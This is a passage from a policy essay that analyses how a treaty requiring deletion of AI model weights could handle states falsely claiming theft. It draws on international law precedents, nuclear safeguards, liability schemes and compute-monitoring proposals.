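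A stricter clause might oblige each party to ensure that no copy of its model survives anywhere. A theft would then put even an honest victim in breach, since it can't erase a file on somebody else's computer. The victim's natural defence would be force majeure. Article 23 of the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to perform an obligation.

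Tribunals apply the force majeure defence strictly. Two French agents helped to sink the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior, and in 1986 France agreed to keep them on a Pacific atoll for three years. It brought them home early and pleaded force majeure, but the arbitrators said the test was "absolute and material impossibility". A party whose weights were stolen could show that it was impossible to delete the thief's copy, but not that it was impossible to delete its own.

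A state also loses the defence if its own conduct caused the problem, but not if it made a good-faith mistake that merely contributed to it. If a laboratory had left its weights on a badly protected server, there could be a long dispute over how bad the protection was. The defence also fails if the state has clearly accepted the risk, so negotiators could rule out force majeure with a single sentence in which every party accepts the risk of theft.

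Article 61 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, on impossibility of performance, helps a state claiming theft even less. It lets a party leave or suspend a treaty after the permanent disappearance or destruction of an object indispensable to carrying it out. A theft of weights doesn't meet that condition, because it creates an extra copy and leaves the original in place.

A theft victim that wanted to keep its model would do better to argue that the thief had broken the treaty first. Under Article 60 of the same convention, a party especially affected by a serious breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the state that committed the breach. A party that still held a stolen copy after the deletion deadline would probably have committed such a breach, but the victim would have to show who had the copy.

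The victim could also plead necessity, which covers an act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. Lawyers are wary of this plea, which Germany used to justify occupying Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914. The plea fails if the act seriously harms other states' essential interests, if the state contributed to the danger, or if the treaty excludes it. A party that kept a model too dangerous for anyone to have would struggle to show that it wasn't harming other states.

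### What must a state have known?

A court would still have to decide whether the party had kept a copy. The Corfu Channel case is a useful precedent. On October 22, 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The explosions killed 45 people and wounded 42, according to the International Court of Justice's short summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*. Albania said it had not known about the mines.

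Britain argued that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's consent, and produced a witness who said he had seen crews loading mines onto two Yugoslav minesweepers. The International Court of Justice (1949) found that this wasn't enough to prove so grave a charge, and it never established who had laid the mines. It also refused to assume that Albania knew about them merely because they were in its waters.

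However, the court held that a state in Albania's position can't simply reply that it knows nothing, and may have to say what it did to find out. Because outsiders can seldom collect evidence on another state's territory, they may also rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as it leaves "no room for reasonable doubt".

Albania's behaviour counted against it. It had watched the channel closely and had fired towards passing British ships. Yet after the British navy found the minefield, Albania protested about the navy but not about the mines. It opened no inquiry, though Greece did.

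The court's experts then tested whether Albanian lookouts could have missed the minelayers. On a moonless night, observers at one lookout post could see a darkened 27-metre boat up to about 1,900 metres away. The minelayers must have come within about 500 metres of the shore and spent at least two hours in the area. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and had warned nobody, and held it responsible by 11 votes to 5.

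A court that followed this reasoning wouldn't accept "hackers must have taken it" as a complete answer. The party would have to describe its search for the thief, and a failure to investigate would count against it. That might catch a cheat that didn't bother to investigate, but a more careful one would announce an inquiry, question its staff and publish a report. The test with the boat has no good equivalent for model weights, because an engineer can copy a file without anyone seeing it.

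The standard of proof would help a cheating party more than the duty to explain would hurt it, because a theft claim works by leaving room for reasonable doubt. In the earlier example where theft was rare, if a model surfaced, there was an 85% chance that the party had kept a copy, and even that would probably not meet the standard. The court also gave its judgment two and a half years after the explosions, and a stolen model might lose most of its value in that time.

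In the same case, Britain had swept the channel for mines against Albania's wishes, partly to secure them before anyone could remove them. The International Court of Justice unanimously found that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty, although the mines it recovered were important evidence. A government that broke into a rival's servers to look for weights stolen from it might likewise prove the theft and still break the law.

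### How do nuclear agreements treat a loss?

Governments plan for lost material when they negotiate nuclear agreements. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the basis for safeguards agreements with countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. Under these agreements, a state that believes it has lost more than a set amount of nuclear material must send the agency a special report without delay. The agency may then check the report with a special inspection.

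The United States applies a similar rule to sites under IAEA safeguards. eCFR's *§ 75.36 Special reports*, an online text of the regulation, requires operators to telephone the national regulator immediately after a loss above the limit in their licence. They must also call if an unexpected change in containment makes unauthorised removal possible, even if nothing seems to be missing.

A duty to report security holes would suit AI weights well, because a victim may never notice a theft but might notice that a server had been open to the internet for a month. Exempting small amounts would make less sense for weights than for uranium. A few grams of uranium are not enough for a bomb, but anyone with one copy of the weights has the whole model.

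The IAEA treats a reported loss of uranium as a reason to look more closely, not as an excuse, because the state could have diverted the uranium to a weapon. Inspectors can compare the state's accounts with the material in its stores. Counting a laboratory's files couldn't confirm a theft of AI weights, because a thief would copy the files and leave the originals in place.

Article 5 of the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material requires a state to report a theft of nuclear material as soon as possible to other states that appear to be affected. The state doesn't have to name a thief. A deletion treaty could copy this rule so that a party whose weights were stolen could warn others without making an accusation it couldn't prove.

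The 1991 START treaty also had a procedure for removing a missile from a party's count after an accidental loss. That is reasonable for a missile at the bottom of the sea, which no longer threatens anyone, but a lost copy of a model may be more dangerous than before because someone else now has it.

### Making false claims harder

No published treaty proposal appears to include detailed rules for claims of stolen weights, so the seven rules considered here are adapted from these precedents or inferred from the incentives. Each rule has to work whether the claimant is an honest victim, a cheat that has kept a copy, or a false accuser that has lost nothing.

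The treaty could set a deadline for declaring past thefts that falls before any weights are deleted. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives parties 120 days to register their chips, and theft notices could be due by the same deadline. A cheating party would then have to make up its theft claim before it knew which version of the model would be found, or where.

But an honest victim can't declare a theft it hasn't noticed. In the earlier example with common theft, 135 of the 270 honest victims would miss the deadline. If the treaty rejected all late claims, it would treat these victims like the 115 cheats. A better rule would accept a late claim only with evidence from outside the party's control, such as records on the thief's server.

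Every party would also be tempted to report a vague suspicion of theft in case it later needed the excuse. The notice should therefore give the dates, model versions and machines involved. It need not name a culprit, and the treaty body could keep it confidential. Confidentiality would make the notice less useful to a government that mainly wanted to embarrass a rival.

Inspectors could also visit the claimant's own laboratory after every theft claim. In the earlier example, examining all claims instead of half would raise the chance of exposing a lie from 25% to 50%, above the 29% at which lying is no longer worthwhile.

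The parties would have to consent to these visits in advance. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, every member of the Executive Council must agree to a challenge inspection, and the first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. The draft also limits these inspections to 20 a year in any one country and lets the inspected party approve the inspectors. If a theft claim automatically triggered an inspection of the claimant's laboratory, no member could veto it.

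This rule would require an honest victim to let foreigners into its laboratory just after a theft. Some of them might come from the country it suspected, so the victim might prefer not to report the theft. A short first visit, limited to the machines that had held the weights, would be easier to accept. A state that falsely claimed a theft would have to accept the same visit. But the rule wouldn't restrain a state that accused another of keeping a copy, since that accuser reports no theft of its own.

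Parties could also register hashes of their saved versions and preserve their access logs from the day they sign. This would be a small burden on an honest party, and the records might later be its only useful evidence. Cheats and false accusers would have fewer dates to choose from when making their claims, though a cheat could leave a version off its list.

Missing logs are hard to judge because companies often delete logs to save space, and a cheat would say that it had done the same. Once the duty to preserve logs begins, inspectors could treat a gap as evidence against the party, much as the judges treated Albania's failure to investigate.

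### Who should pay when a model surfaces?

The most direct way to defeat the excuse is strict liability, under which a party would pay a penalty whenever its model surfaced, however the copy got out. Space law has a similar rule for damage that a state's satellites cause on the ground. The Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars after one of its nuclear-powered satellites broke up over Canadian territory in 1978.

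Strict liability deters cheating only to the extent that keeping a copy makes the penalty more likely. An honest victim may have to pay too, if the thief's copy surfaces. Let *t* again be the chance of theft and *s* the chance that any one copy surfaces. A kept copy adds to the chance of paying only when it surfaces and no stolen copy does, so the increase is

s(1 − ts)

The table uses the earlier invented numbers. The penalty is 20, and each copy has a 50% chance of surfacing. A kept copy is worth 10 if a thief has the model and 4 if not.

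| Chance of theft | Value of keeping a copy | Extra penalty expected from keeping it | Penalty expected even after deletion | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 10 | 0 | Delete |
| 30% | 5.8 | 8.5 | 3 | Delete |
| 50% | 7 | 7.5 | 5 | Delete |
| 100% | 10 | 5 | 10 | Keep |

When a plausible theft claim could halve the risk of punishment, the expected penalty was only 3, and keeping a copy was the better choice even without a theft. Strict liability makes deletion the better choice until the chance of theft reaches about 55%. Above that, it fails because a party that is sure of the theft expects a large penalty even if it deletes its copy. To make such a party delete, the penalty would have to exceed 40, and an honest victim would then expect to lose at least 20 for someone else's crime.

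The rule would also discourage victims from reporting thefts, because a report helps other governments look for the copy, and the victim pays if they find it. A thief could even release the stolen model to make its owner pay.

Leniency has the opposite problem, because every cheat would report a theft if doing so cancelled the penalty. A partial discount is a compromise. Suppose the penalty falls from 20 to 12 when a party reports the theft before the model surfaces, and that reporting does harm equivalent to a penalty of 2 through embarrassment and exposed secrets. A victim that knows a thief has a copy, and sees a 50% chance that it will surface, expects to lose 10 if it stays silent and 8 if it reports (half of 12, plus 2), so it reports.

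A cheat that kept one copy could get the same discount by filing a false report. If it loses another 12 when the lie is exposed, lying stops being worthwhile once inspectors expose about one false report in six. A larger discount would encourage more honest reports but would require better inspectors. Any version of the rule will either reward some liars, if it takes parties' reports into account, or punish some victims, if it doesn't.

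The kind of penalty may matter as much as its size. Scher and colleagues list extra monitoring, the surrender of AI hardware and sanctions among the responses to a violation. Surrendering chips would hurt a cheat more than an honest victim of theft, because the cheat would also lose some of its ability to run the hidden copy. Governments could demand chips automatically whenever a supposedly deleted model surfaced, and impose sanctions only if they could show that the party had kept a copy.

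### Counting a lost copy as a surviving one

The rule on broken chips in the draft by Scher and colleagues suggests another way to remove the reward for a false claim. A broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction. Parties may not destroy chips unsupervised or resell the parts without permission. A party therefore gains nothing by claiming a chip has failed.

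A deletion treaty could require a party that reports a copy of its weights stolen to list that copy as still existing, and to accept extra inspections or a smaller chip allowance until officials certify that the copy has been destroyed. Nobody would have to decide whether the theft had happened. A party would gain little by inventing a theft, and a real victim would have a reason to help find the thief.

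The analogy fails when the copy has to come off the list. The owner of a broken chip can hand it to an inspector, but a theft victim no longer has the stolen file. Even if police seized the thief's drive, no official could truthfully certify that it held the only copy, so an honest victim might face extra inspections forever.

A time limit on the inquiry would help. If the model's value fell by a factor of four each year, as replacement costs have, the copy would be worth a sixteenth as much after two years, and inspectors could reasonably drop the matter. But a treaty that froze AI development would slow that decline, so regular reviews of whether the model was still dangerous would be safer than a fixed date.

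The rule also covers only reported copies. Officials can't count copies of a file as they can count chips, so a party that had secretly kept a copy would not list it.

### Making it easier for victims to comply

The treaty could let a robbed party place one copy in escrow instead of deleting everything. The party may accept deletion more readily if it can get its model back when needed, and a hidden copy would add less to what it could obtain lawfully. If a hidden copy's value to a party that was sure of a theft fell from 10 to 4, it would be worth less than the extra 5 the party expected to pay under strict liability. Deleting every copy except the one in escrow would then be the better choice.

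Letting parties that report a theft keep a sealed copy in escrow would give cheats and false accusers more reason to invent thefts. Negotiators could remove that incentive by offering escrow to everyone, but then every party would keep a copy of its model. They could also require proof that somebody was using the model before the seal could be broken. A cheat might leak its own hidden copy to create that proof, though this would give the model to its rivals. Escrow could also easily become permanent, as the smallpox stocks have outlasted every date set for destroying them.

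An amnesty would let anyone surrender a banned copy without punishment. It would help a thief that wanted to comply but couldn't publicly confess to espionage. It would also help an honest party that found a forgotten checkpoint after the deadline and might otherwise destroy it in secret, repeating Iraq's mistake. The offer should end for a party once inspectors start investigating it, or a cheat could keep its copy until it was about to be caught.

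A surrendered copy wouldn't always reassure the victim. Suppose the victim had put the chance of theft at 30% before a stolen copy was handed in. If it now thinks there is a 40% chance that the thief kept a duplicate, it has more to fear than before. A cheat could also anonymously hand in a copy of its own model to make an invented theft look real. The treaty body would therefore need to know who had surrendered each copy, even if it told no one else.

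Parties could also delete their models in matched stages, starting with the oldest, and continue only if no model from an earlier stage had resurfaced. An honest victim could then learn a little about its rivals before deleting its best model. But a cheat could delete its old models and hide only the newest, and each stage would give a false accuser another chance to halt the process.

Delaying deletion also gives thieves more time. If the risk of theft were 2% a month, a model deleted after a year would have about a 22% chance of being stolen first. Scher and colleagues see a similar problem with collecting AI chips in stages, which would give states more opportunities to hide some.

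| Rule | Honest victim | Cheat with a kept copy | False accuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for declaring thefts | Safe only if it noticed the theft in time | Must invent its story early | Must commit to details early |
| Inspection after every theft claim | Can support its claim but exposes secrets | Risks discovery | Must open its own laboratory |
| Lodged hashes and preserved logs | Has evidence to show | Has fewer dates to choose from | Has fewer dates to choose from |
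| Liability whatever the route | Pays for the thief's copy | Loses its excuse | Gains less from inventing a theft |
| Escrow for a robbed party | Can recover its model | May get a sealed copy by lying | May get a sealed copy by lying |
| Amnesty for surrendered copies | May learn that a thief had one | Can stage a surrender | Little effect |
| Deletion in matched stages | Gives up less at a time | Can hide only its best model | Has more chances to halt deletion |

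Requiring parties to preserve logs looks like the safest rule, because it does honest parties little harm. Strict liability does the most to defeat the excuse, but states that fear theft might refuse to sign unless the treaty also protected victims, such as through escrow.

### Watching chips instead of files

None of the seven rules would uncover hidden files. Inspectors might do better to focus on stopping anyone from running a banned model. Scher and colleagues want continuous monitoring of large groups of AI chips. Their methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeating some of the work that operators declare. If the monitors can't tell what the chips are doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

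Inspectors could expose a kept copy by repeating some of the operator's recorded jobs. An operator that secretly ran a banned model would have to record the job as the work of a permitted one. When inspectors repeated that job with the permitted model, the answers wouldn't match. If they repeated a random 1% of jobs, they would have a 99% chance of catching an operator that had disguised 500 jobs, but only a 39% chance of catching one that had disguised 50.

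Many of the other tools are better at detecting training, but a kept copy is already trained. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes slowing the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips. The groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together, but a single group could still run a hidden model and send out text.

The same paper describes compute accounting, in which a data centre shows that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a large training run. Suppose a centre with 100,000 chips accounts for 99.9% of its capacity. The remaining 0.1% is equivalent to 100 chips, far too few to train a frontier model but enough to run six copies of a model that needs 16 chips.

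According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, monitoring inference is difficult because inspectors would have to know about all the inference taking place. Even strong security around the weights wouldn't help with a copy that had already been moved elsewhere.

Inspectors would also miss a model on a cluster too small to fall under the system. Military computers may be a larger gap. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, and they expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring. A government with a hidden model would probably run it on military computers.

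Chip monitoring would still make a theft claim less useful. A party caught running a banned model on its own chips couldn't blame an old theft, so it would have to claim that intruders had used its machines. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI makes such a claim conceivable, but it would be harder to believe if the chips were constantly monitored.

### Inspectors inside the laboratories

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. Choussat and Khoja are researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation. Under their plan, which they call whole-lab inspection, inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question employees, and read company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but they could not change anything.

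Most AI companies already record much of this information, including what employees type and see on their screens, and AI agents could search it for possible violations. Choussat and Khoja therefore think two governments could verify a slowdown without waiting years for new technology, if they were willing to let inspectors in.

The plan is meant to slow the development of new models and doesn't deal with stored copies of old ones. But its inspectors could be very useful in a dispute about theft, because they would have seen the records before anyone had a reason to alter them. If a party later said that hackers had taken its weights in April, the inspectors could check whether its security team had noticed anything that month. Inspections would also make it harder for a director to order a secret copy through the company's usual channels.

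They would still miss a copy somebody had made before they arrived, or one an intelligence agency kept elsewhere. To find hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja rely on chip tracking, satellite images and electricity use, none of which would reveal a drive in a safe.

Choussat and Khoja also argue that inspections would cost companies little secrecy, because foreign states can already steal their research and models through insiders, hacking or tampered hardware. That may be right, but the possibility of such theft also makes the excuse more believable. Inspectors would add to the list of suspects because they would come from a rival country. Companies could reduce that problem by showing inspectors who had opened the weights without letting the inspectors open them.

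### The test-ban compromise of 1963

Even with all these measures, governments could not be certain that every party had complied. How much doubt to accept is a political decision, as it was in the nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s. Seismographs could detect many underground explosions but could not always distinguish a small one from an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and by early 1963 it had lowered its demand to seven visits a year. The Soviet Union, which feared that inspectors would spy, offered two or three.

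Scientists could estimate the chance of finding a secret test with a given number of visits, but they couldn't say what chance was high enough. In an invented example, 70 tremors a year look suspicious and one of them is a bomb. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 4% chance of finding it with three visits and a 10% chance with seven. A government that thought a single secret test wouldn't matter much might accept either chance, but one that wanted near certainty would accept neither.

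The two sides never agreed on a number, so they left underground tests out of the treaty and banned nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as an example of negotiators working within the limits of what they could verify. Some doubt remained about verifying even these bans. Critics warned that the Soviet Union might test secretly in deep space, but the US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

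Scher and colleagues make a similar compromise for AI by restricting training, which inspectors can check fairly well, and leaving existing models in use. A deletion clause would be harder to check, like the ban on underground tests that negotiators gave up. Governments could still agree to one if they thought a few hidden copies would be less dangerous than leaving every model in use.
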